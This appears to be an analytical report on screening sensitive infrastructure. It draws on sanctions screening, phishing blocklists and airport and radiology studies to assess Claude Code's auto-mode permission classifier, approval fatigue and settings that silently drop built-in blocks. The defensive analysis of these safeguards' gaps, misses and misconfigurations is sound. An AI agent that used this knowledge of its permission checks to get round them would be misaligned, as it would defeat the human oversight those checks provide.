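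Banks face the same problem when they check customers and payments against lists of sanctioned people and companies. They often use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. Allen and Hatfield (2025), both at the Federal Reserve Board, compared this method with language models in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*

They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from United States sanctions lists and compared each with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, and two variations written with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One variation referred to the same organisation or address and the other to a different one. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited" but not "Haven Banking Co." Eight models from four families scored the resulting 2,756 comparisons from 0 to 100.

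The larger model in each family produced on average 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and found about as many matches as the larger ones. Fuzzy matching tended to give high scores to both kinds of variation. The language models mostly gave scores near 0 or 100, so their results barely changed when Allen and Hatfield moved the threshold between 80 and 95.

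The language models were much slower than fuzzy matching. The larger ones took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, while fuzzy matching took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried fuzzy matching for the clear cases and a language model only for the uncertain ones. This cut the larger models' time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy, although Allen and Hatfield had chosen the cut-offs between clear and uncertain cases by looking at screening results.

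The test was easier than real screening in some respects. Half the comparisons were true matches, whereas almost none of a bank's customers are on any list. The test also left out personal names and names transliterated from languages such as Arabic, Russian or Chinese, which are common on sanctions lists, and it didn't search a complete list. The models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

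Host names would be a hard case for fuzzy matching. Levenshtein similarity, one of the methods in the study, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. `payments-prod-2` and `payments-prod-3` score 93 out of 100, although they are different machines. `payments-prod-2` and `payments-prod-2.eu.example.com` could refer to the same machine, but they score only 50. A language model would probably classify both pairs correctly because it has learned how people usually write host names.

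Allen and Hatfield suggest that their models did well partly because of knowledge of things like common company suffixes and the street layout of major cities. Such public knowledge does not help connect heron with 10.0.4.17.

One solution is to put more information in the list. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes how compliance work is moving from matching names to matching on context. If someone mentions Stephen and a friend asks which one, the speaker will probably mention Stephen's school or a former partner, not his tax number. OpenSanctions, which collects sanctions data, has tested language models that use such details to find duplicate records, and the results are already changing what data it gathers.

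Auto mode's entries are in prose, so they can include such details. An entry could describe heron as the customer database, give its address and aliases, and mention that developers usually reach it through a tunnel on their own machine. The classifier would then have a good chance of recognising a command that accesses heron without naming it. A permission system could also look up the address and the listed name in the cloud provider's records to check whether both refer to the same resource, which would work even if nobody had written down the alias.

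## How names and lists go out of date

An entry that gives heron's address as `10.0.4.17` is correct only until somebody moves the database. After that, it may flag a test server that now has that address. Name rules go out of date too, because a machine can change its role and keep its name. Drift is the growing mismatch between a rule or list and the infrastructure it describes. The table shows how some common events affect a rule that flags "prod" and a list of names.

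| Event | Rule that flags "prod" | List of names |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A team creates a sensitive target | Flags it immediately if the name contains "prod" | Misses it until someone adds it |
| Someone renames a listed target | Flags it or not, depending on the new name | Misses it, because the entry still has the old name |
| A test machine goes into live use | Misses it unless someone also renames it | Misses it until someone notices and adds it |
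| Someone copies a production database | Flags the copy if its name contains "prod" | Leaves the copy unflagged, even if it holds real customer records |
| A team retires a listed target and reuses its name | Flags the new target if the name contains "prod" | Flags the new target, whatever it is |

Both methods tend to miss a test machine that goes into live use. Suppose a team builds a prototype on `bookings-staging` and customers start to rely on it. Renaming the machine would break other software that refers to it, so the name stays. The "prod" rule still doesn't flag the machine, which was correct only while it was used for testing. Nobody has created a new machine, so nothing prompts anyone to update the list.

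A reused name usually causes only a false alarm on a list of sensitive targets, but it can do more harm on a list of trusted places. If a company gives up a storage bucket but leaves its name on the trusted list, a stranger may be able to register that name with the cloud provider. The agent could then send company data to the stranger's bucket.

### A model of coverage

Suppose that each month a fraction m of the sensitive targets disappears and the same number of new ones appears. Someone adds each new target to the list with probability q. Let c(t) be the list's coverage, the share of sensitive targets on it after t months.

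A month later, a share 1 − m of the targets are survivors, and the list covers the same proportion of them as before. The remaining share m are new, and the list covers a proportion q of those. So:

c(t + 1) = (1 − m) × c(t) + m × q

Subtracting q from both sides gives c(t + 1) − q = (1 − m) × [c(t) − q]. The gap between coverage and q therefore shrinks by the same factor every month. If coverage starts at c0, then after t months it is

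c(t) = q + (c0 − q)(1 − m)^t

With c0 = 95%, q = 50% and m = 5%, coverage after a year is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.95^12, or about 74%. The table compares that list with two others that have the same m.

| List | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Good first list, half of new targets added | 95% | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Poor first list, half of new targets added | 60% | 55% | 53% | 50% |
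| Poor first list, 90% of new targets added | 60% | 74% | 81% | 89% |

The starting value matters less over time because (1 − m)^t approaches zero. A company that compiles a poor list but adds 90% of its new targets catches up with the careful first list in about a year and has much better coverage after five.

A list's length is a misleading sign of how current it is. If the company has 100 sensitive targets and nobody deletes old entries, the first list in the table grows from 95 entries to 125 in a year, and about 51 of the 125 refer to targets that no longer exist.

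Regular reviews raise coverage, but it falls again after each one. If a yearly review brings the first list back to 95%, coverage averages about 84% and drops to 74% just before the next review. With a review every three months, coverage never falls below about 89%.

In the model, people list a new target immediately or never. In practice, someone may notice an omission later. If each unlisted target has a 5% chance of being found each month, coverage settles at about 74% instead of 50%. The model also works for a growing or shrinking company if m is the share of targets at the end of the month that are new.

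### The same model for a name rule

For a name rule, q is the share of new sensitive targets whose names match the rule. If the rule covers 70% of sensitive targets today and people keep naming new ones the same way, q is also 70% and coverage stays at 70%. With the values above, a list that starts at 95% coverage falls below 70% after about 16 months.

A name rule covers a smaller share of sensitive targets when people change how they name things. Suppose a new infrastructure team prefers "live" to "prod", so only 20% of new sensitive targets match the rule. The rule's coverage then falls from 70% to 47% in a year. The rule is still easier to repair than an old list, because adding "live" covers every target with that word in its name, while a list needs a separate entry for each one.

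Targets that go from test to live use lower q for both methods, since they are newly sensitive but keep their old names.

### How quickly infrastructure changes

A realistic value for m depends on what the list names. *Complexity at Scale* (2025) analysed 14 days of data on about 28,000 microservices at Alibaba. A microservice is a small program that does one job within a larger application. In that time, 64 new services appeared and 157 disappeared. The researchers had no record of launches and retirements, so they inferred both from activity. They counted a service as retired only if it was absent for much longer than its usual pauses.

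At that rate, new services make up about 0.5% of the total each month. Retirements are more frequent, at about 1.2% a month. They leave dead entries in the list but don't lower its coverage if listed and unlisted services are equally likely to be retired. With m = 0.5%, the list that starts at 95% would still cover about 92% after a year, even if people added only half of the new services.

The study also cites figures for Meta, which had about 18,500 services and typically created 12 and retired 4 a day. (The paper gives the medians for Meta and Alibaba in the opposite order, but its totals for Alibaba fit only the order used here.) Meta's figures make m about 2% a month, so coverage would fall to 85% in a year. The 5% in the example may therefore be too high for services at a large company. But both companies are unusually large, and the figures cover all services, not just sensitive ones.

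A service's running copies, called instances, change much faster than the service itself. Alibaba had 1,240 services that grew and shrank on a daily cycle, and their number of instances changed by 43% on an average day. *Which Types of Heterogeneity Matter for Root Cause Localization in Microservice Systems?* (2026) also describes how engineers change services cautiously while automatic scaling constantly adds and removes instances. The paper's fault-finding tool therefore maps services and the machines they run on, and ignores individual instances.

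A list of sensitive targets should probably do the same. An entry for everything in the payments namespace covers an instance that started a minute ago, but an entry for `payments-prod-2` may be out of date by the evening.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found even faster turnover among MCP servers, which give AI agents access to tools and data through a standard protocol. The researchers confirmed 464 on the public internet on July 21, but three days later 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers. The researchers think many of these servers run only for a single job or session. They also warn that a server may come back at a different address with the same security flaw, in which case a list of addresses would miss it.

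That rate would not hold over a whole month, because the short-lived servers disappear first and the lasting ones remain. Of the 41 servers with the most serious security flaws, only 9 (22%) had gone. A single value of m doesn't reflect such differences. If a company's sensitive targets are mostly databases that run for years, its list will age more slowly than its overall turnover suggests. But the study's severity ratings describe security flaws, not the harm a wrong command would do, so they don't show that sensitive targets last longer.

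### Changes outside the usual process

A company can raise q by automatically listing targets when it creates them. Many companies define their cloud resources in configuration files, so a script could add every new database in those files to the list. This works only if the files match what is running.

Engineers call differences between the configuration files and the actual resources "configuration drift". According to *RIVA* (2026), a cloud provider's errors can cause drift while a resource is being created, and manual fixes, automatic scaling and emergency changes can cause it later. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers bypass the files. In an emergency, they change the resource directly and may never copy the change back to the files. They also make direct changes when trying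 out settings, because clicking a button is much quicker than writing and deploying code for every trial.

The team that maintains the files may not find out about these changes and has trouble telling which resources are temporary. An automatic list would therefore tend to leave out resources that engineers created directly. If 90% of new sensitive targets go through the files, and people remember to list half of the rest by hand, q is 95%, which is still far better than relying on memory for everything.

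Software can compare the files with the running infrastructure, but it may report more differences than people want to read. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents a tool that sorts changes into four levels of risk, using more than 60 rules about the type of resource and the setting that changed. In more than 150 Terraform workspaces, it cut the number of alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. Rules about resource types have an advantage over name rules here because they still apply to a new database if somebody names it `heron`.

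These studies help estimate m and give reasons why q falls short of 100%, but they don't measure q. A company can estimate its own q by finding the sensitive targets it created in the last three months and checking how many are on the list. It could also create a few decoy production hosts and see how long they stay off the list. *PhishTime* ran a similar test on the blocklists that browsers use against phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Over nine months, the researchers launched and reported 2,862 harmless imitations to measure how quickly and completely the blocklists picked them up.

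### How quickly blocklists catch phishing sites

Phishing sites turn over extremely quickly, and they allow a direct comparison between lists and general rules. Sheng and colleagues (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, tested eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing sites that were less than 30 minutes old. Most blocklists caught less than 20% of the sites at first. After 12 hours, the blocklists contained between 47% and 83% of the sites, but 63% of the phishing campaigns had lasted less than two hours.

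Two of the toolbars also used heuristics, or general rules about what a phishing site looks like. These two toolbars caught significantly more of the sites at the start than those that used only lists. A name rule has the same advantage over a list of hosts.

Google later found that short-lived sites were still a problem for lists. Until 2024, the standard protection in its Chrome browser used a list stored on the user's device and refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. But according to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. Chrome now checks sites against the list on Google's servers in real time. This removes the delay in distributing the list, but not the delay in discovering a site and adding it. Phishing campaigns can last longer. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites a finding that the average one took 21 hours from its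 start to its last victim.

Some lists also add entries long after other lists have. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared several blocklists with the one run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Phishing.Database listed the same domains a median of 64 days later, and Phishunt.io a median of 931 days later.

Reporting missed phishing sites greatly increases detection. In *PhishLang* (2024), researchers found phishing sites with their own detector and reported the ones that existing protections had missed. Google's detection rate rose from 35% to 73% for one type of evasive site, and Microsoft's rose from 18% to 86% for another. The reports raised the share of new sites that ended up on the lists, though only after a delay.

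Recent results for lists are still poor. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, ran an AI system that visits suspicious websites, tries their forms and checks their claims. Between October 1 and October 28, 2026, it identified 4,042 new scam sites, and at least 71% of them were missing from all four blocklists the researchers checked. The sites included fake investment platforms and job offers, so the result isn't comparable with the figures from 2009. The sample contains only sites the system found, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

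General rules can find related phishing sites before anyone lists them. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 addresses that weren't in the researchers' data, and 80.5% of these were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. The researchers take the rest as evidence that some phishing sites evade detection well, but some could be false alarms. To check for false alarms, they compared the results with a list of popular websites. They found no matches, but the system could still have made mistakes about obscure sites.

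Heuristics also need maintenance. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) describes a detector that recognises pages imitating well-known brands. If a bank redesigns its login page, the detector will flag the bank's real page until someone updates the reference images. Similarly, a rule that treats names containing "prod" as sensitive would start raising false alarms if a company began putting "prod" in the names of test copies.

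Lists of infrastructure can probably be kept more current than phishing blocklists. Criminals hide their sites, so the people who maintain blocklists have to discover them from outside, while a company creates its own databases and could list each one on the day it starts running. A machine that gradually comes into live use is more like a phishing site, because nobody announces the change.

### Changes to the defaults

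A company's protection can also change when the software vendor changes the defaults, even if the company's infrastructure stays the same. Anthropic added Claude Code's "prod" default in version 2.1.195, on June 26, 2026, along with defaults for protected infrastructure and for places that hold personal or regulated data. Earlier versions could read a user's own entries on these subjects, but only as background information, with no built-in rules attached.

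Three versions later, Anthropic widened the entry for personal and regulated data to cover confidential business data and credentials. It also added the question of who may receive the data. If a company had listed every place that held personal data, its list would have become incomplete under the new definition.

Until July 15, Claude Code treated branches named `main` and `master` as protected unless the user named others. Version 2.1.211 removed that default. Auto mode used to allow pushes to the agent's working branch and to branches the agent had created, and routine pushes to the default branch. It now allows pushes to almost any branch of the working repository. In many repositories, a push to `main` automatically releases new code to customers. A company that wants a person to approve those pushes has to add its own rule.

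These changes were easy to overlook. The release notes for version 2.1.195, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.195*, list a dozen changes, none of them about sensitive targets. Tech Dev Notes, an independent site that tracks the software, does record new wording on production and several safety rules in *Claude Code 2.1.195* (2026). Anthropic's configuration guide explained the additions and the removal in September 2026, but Anthropic had dropped those explanations by late October.

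The model that interprets the defaults can change too. On July 14, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 the default permission classifier for most users, and this could have affected which hosts auto mode flags.

The command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the built-in rules, so an administrator can save the output after each update and compare it with the previous version. A copy in the settings file would no longer be updated, so the saved text should serve only as a record. To detect a change in how the classifier interprets the rules, the administrator would need to run a fixed set of test commands against harmless hosts, some with "prod" in their names and some without.

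## Rare targets and frequent alarms: evidence from security screening and approval prompts

The comparison for the invented inventory gave every false alarm the same weight, which is less reasonable if a person has to answer each one. Psychologists have studied similar work, mostly at airport checkpoints and in hospitals, where people examine one image after another and rarely find what they are looking for.

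### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the prevalence effect.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reported a similar experiment, except that ten of the twenty participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The participants, all young adults, looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among blurred grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each person did 200 searches with a tool present half the time, 200 with one present 10% of the time, and 1,000 with one present 2% of the time. The values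 of d′ and c in the table follow from the average rates of the group without the key.

| Prevalence | Misses without the key | False alarms without the key | d′ | c | Misses with the key |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Without the key, misses tripled but d′ didn't change. People could distinguish tools from other objects as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before they reported one. (The perfect match in d′ is partly luck, since the three false-alarm rates come from only about seven, four and six false alarms.)

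Raising the threshold when targets become rare is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. In that case, the best criterion for a d′ of 3.7 rises by about 1.05 when prevalence drops from 50% to 2%. The volunteers raised theirs by about 0.8. The shift becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a missed bomb or a deleted customer database.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, low prevalence made people less willing to report a target, raising the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on d′, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, but its direction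 is fairly secure. Most low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of the pictures, which is probably much more often than a coding agent does something dangerous.

The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after each picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Airport screeners get little feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the size of the effect in the field. In some tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to report a category as it became rarer.

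Developers answering approval prompts may get feedback closer to that in the laboratory. They usually see an approved command work a moment later, which resembles being told "correct", but they seldom learn what a refused command would have done.

### Hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff attributed most of the extra misses to haste. Someone who has answered "no tool" forty times in a row may notice a hammer just as they press the wrong key. The searches before a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than those before a hit, and 94% of the corrections fixed misses.

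With the key, the miss rates at the three prevalence levels didn't differ significantly. But 10% is more than twice 4%, and the 2% condition gave each person only 20 tools to find, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected with ten people per group.

Later work suggests that haste explains only part of the problem. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe published a follow-up in 2009, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the abstract of another experiment, in which 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as they would with a lower threshold, but people didn't give the very frequent "yes" answers any faster, as they should have if the errors came simply from rushing the usual answer.

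One leading explanation for why people miss rare targets involves two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a target, and how long they search before giving up. A correction key can help someone who saw a target such as a hammer and pressed the wrong button, but not someone who stopped looking too early or decided that the hammer was a toy. With an approval prompt, the user can't correct even a wrong button press if the approved command immediately deletes a database.

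### Trained screeners and radiologists

Professionals show the effect too. In a 2013 study, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on five blocks of simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. Half of the bags in the fourth block contained a threat, compared with at most 5% in the other blocks, and the screeners received feedback only in the fourth. They detected threats better in that block than in the first three, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

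Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. The session also differed from clinical work in other ways. For example, a false alarm didn't mean that a healthy woman had to come back for more tests.

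Other studies of medical images found no effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 in which prevalence did not significantly affect accuracy. They note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss rare targets more often, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the shift between novices and professionals, or between medical images and simulated baggage.

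The rarity of a particular kind of target can also matter. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

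Similarly, a developer who often has to refuse careless edits could stay alert to them and still approve the one command all year that would drop a production table.

### Test images and other remedies

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a 2007 study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. These included having two people search together, forcing slower answers, and adding common targets in the hope that people would also notice the rare ones. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they probably changed people's willingness to say "yes" more than their ability to see the target.

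False feedback has a similar effect. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses, and the participants then found more of the rare targets. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report cancer.

Airports use a continuous version of the bursts. Software projects pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, which raises the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%. This also lets the airport measure how often each screener misses an item. But 2% to 4% is still low prevalence by laboratory standards, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images into breast screening didn't improve detection over having two people screen each case.

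A company could insert harmless test prompts among its developers' real ones in the same way. It could at least use them to measure how many dangerous commands people approve. The baggage experiments suggest that the test prompts would also make people refuse more ordinary commands, so using them is worthwhile only if refusals cause little disruption.

### Alarms that are usually wrong

Airports also have machines that flag bags for possible explosives. In some countries, a flagged bag goes straight to a second officer, who searches it by hand or tests it for traces of explosives. In others, the machine draws a red frame on the X-ray image and the first screener decides whether the alarm is real. Similarly, when an agent's target is flagged, the permission system can either block the action or show the user a prompt.

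In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners with three simulated machines of the second kind. CASRA, the research centre that ran the study, gives the details in its newsletter, *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). The first machine resembled those in use at the time, the second had a stricter threshold, and the third was like the first but operated on only a quarter of the bags. In the table, a screener "follows" an alarm by judging that the bag contains a threat.

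| Machine | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners followed |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 30% | 28% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 50% | 48% |
| Standard, on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners followed was close to the share that were true. They followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. With the standard machine, they cleared most of the false alarms, so they sent barely more harmless bags for a search than with the other two machines.

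The harm came from the true alarms that screeners dismissed. Trained screeners are good at recognising the wires and detonator of a complete bomb, and they found 79% to 88% of complete bombs whichever machine they had. A bare block of explosive, however, looks like harmless organic material. The standard machine flagged 86% of bare explosives, but screeners ignored about half of those alarms, so they acted on alarms for only roughly 43% of bare explosives. The strict machine would have caught 60% if every bag it flagged had gone straight to a search.

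Lowering the threshold can therefore protect fewer targets when a person has to confirm each alarm. Hügli and colleagues call this a cry-wolf effect and recommend clear instructions for handling alarms when fewer than half of them are true. CASRA advises sending every flagged bag for a further search, which it considers workable if the machine flags about 5% of bags but not if it flags 20%.

Alarms at a real checkpoint would be wrong even more often. The rates in the table imply that 8% or 9% of the test bags contained explosives, while CASRA puts the share at real checkpoints, counting test images and undercover tests, at 1% to 2%. At that share, about 4% to 8% of the standard machine's alarms would be true. If screeners kept following alarms as often as the alarms were true, they would dismiss nearly all of them, though the experiment didn't test alarms that were so rarely true.

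An alarm can also distract people from a different danger. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Their simulated machine was designed to detect only explosives, with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. For some screeners, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags, while for others, some or all were on bags that contained a gun or a knife, with the alarm's red frame in the wrong place.

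The screeners' miss rate for knives rose by about eight percentage points when the machine made errors of the second kind. They still found 90% to 93% of the bombs, and their own false alarms didn't change significantly. Similarly, a prompt that warns about a production host might draw attention away from the part of the same command that sends a file to an outside address.

The screeners in this experiment handled wrong alarms better than those in the earlier experiment, possibly because 60% of the machine's alarms on explosives were correct and the bombs were easy to recognise. Prohibited items were also common, appearing in 24% of the bags. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more harm at real checkpoints, where prohibited items are rarer.

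### Approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively. It notes that, by contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

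The approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of the prompts. Danger alone would not explain a 3% refusal rate in that case, and users probably refuse many harmless commands because they would rather do the task another way. The comparison with plans doesn't help much either, because people often send a plan back to improve it.

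People's settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules covered either every shell command or a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether, which turns off true alarms as well as false ones.

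The controlled study, in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, also measured what people do. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

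| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught six. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Having similar people check the commands the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

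Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. This looks like the prevalence effect or fatigue, but telling them apart would require the share of harmless commands that testers refused at each stage, which the published figures don't include. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

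If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, as real users do, their d′ was only about 0.8. That would mean they had trouble telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, as well as a high threshold for refusing. Rarity alone can't explain why they missed 83% of dangerous commands near the start of a session, because the volunteers searching for tools missed 31% at their worst. Those volunteers just had to search, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone trying to get code to work. Judging a command may also require knowing what it does and what else depends on its target.

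The testers also worked in a study environment, with no data of their own to lose. Someone whose own customer database was at stake would presumably read more carefully, at least at first. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a regression for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he would still prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

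### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm here means a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

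These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the comparison included only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review. That selection can make the two modes look different even if their overall rates of serious harm are the same. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 sessions involve serious harm in both modes, and that the pipeline flags all of them. If it also flags 149 harmless manual sessions, the harmful share is 10 out of 159, or 6.3%. If it flags 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the share is 10 out of 417, or 2.4%. These invented numbers match Anthropic's percentages, even though auto mode prevents no harm in the example.

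The pipeline might well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance because the sessions are longer or because blocked attempts look suspicious. It might also flag fewer, in which case the comparison understates auto mode's advantage. The number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode would help settle this, but Anthropic's account includes neither.

Auto mode was also optional at the time, so users chose their own mode. People who worked on production systems may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people who choose manual approval may also be more careful than average, which would make it look better. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model's grades can be wrong in ways that differ between the modes.

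The controlled study avoids most of these problems because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. It is much better evidence that auto mode stops more dangerous commands than people do when they are busy with something else, but it doesn't show how much harm this prevents in real projects. Anthropic could measure that by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other, then grading a random sample of all their sessions.

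### How far the comparison with screening goes

Approving an agent's commands is like screening bags in the ways that should produce a prevalence effect. Dangerous commands are rare, the decisions are repetitive (Anthropic mentions dozens or hundreds a day), and one miss can do far more harm than many false alarms. The experiments are therefore evidence against using a broad name rule to generate prompts. In the invented inventory, only 27% of the targets the rule flagged were sensitive, and most actions on those would be harmless too, so nearly every prompt would be a false alarm.

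Narrowing the prompts has limited benefits. Suppose a rule cuts 1,000 prompts to 20 and keeps the single dangerous one. The prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, which would still count as low in most prevalence experiments. The user is also interrupted far less often, but the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts. Hügli and colleagues' advice to give clear instructions may be more useful. For example, a company could require anyone who approves a change to a production database to check first that a recent backup exists, however routine the change looks.

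The permission classifier doesn't get tired or bored. In the controlled study, auto mode's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. Earlier events can still affect its decisions. In some of the misses Anthropic examined, it treated the user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one later. But a long run of harmless commands wouldn't necessarily cause that mistake.

The agent also can't dismiss a block the way a screener can dismiss a red frame. The block comes with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the restriction. If an agent tries to delete a shared folder when it only needs to remove its own temporary files, it can delete those files instead, and the false alarm delays the agent by only a few seconds. But a safer way doesn't always exist. If the user asks the agent to restart a production service, it can't complete the task without restarting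 the service.

Repeated false alarms can also bring the prompts back, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after twenty blocks in a session. Twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' work, but about 57 at the 35% rate that Ji and colleagues found on their deliberately hard production tasks. In the second case, the developer would be answering prompts about production systems after a long series of blocks, nearly all of them wrong. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process because nobody is there to answer.

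## Replacing a default with a list, or adding to it

After auto mode wrongly blocks actions on hosts such as `product-catalog-dev` a few times, a developer may tell it which hosts really are production. This can switch off the rule about "prod" names, even though it looks like only giving the classifier extra information. In Claude Code, that can happen when the developer leaves the marker `"$defaults"` out of a list in the settings file, or names a specific target in an entry that previously had a broad default.

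### Leaving out `"$defaults"`

Auto mode keeps its prose instructions in four lists. `environment` describes the infrastructure, `hard_deny` contains blocks that no request can clear, `soft_deny` contains blocks that an explicit request can clear, and `allow` contains exceptions to the soft blocks. According to Anthropic, writing one of these lists replaces all its built-in entries unless the list includes `"$defaults"`. Claude Code inserts the built-in entries wherever that text appears, and the user keeps receiving changes to them in later releases.

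A `soft_deny` list without the marker discards every built-in soft block, including those on production deployments and on force pushes, which overwrite a repository's history. A `hard_deny` list without it discards the built-in block on leaking data. An `allow` list without it discards exceptions, which mostly causes more blocks.

An `environment` list without the marker leaves the blocks in place but discards the descriptions that some of them depend on. The classifier would still have a rule against opening shells on sensitive remote targets, but not the entry that defines "prod" hosts as sensitive. It might still treat payments-prod-2 as sensitive because of its name, but Anthropic doesn't document whether it would.

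Anthropic's *Settings reference* advises users to put `"$defaults"` in every list they write, and warns that their own rules can otherwise replace the built-in ones. At least one built-in rule is an exception. Since October 31, 2026, an `allow` list without `"$defaults"` no longer removes a rule about scheduled-task prompts.

If several settings files define the same list, Claude Code combines their entries. An administrator who includes `"$defaults"` in the organisation's list therefore probably keeps the built-in entries for every developer, even those whose personal lists omit the marker. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case.

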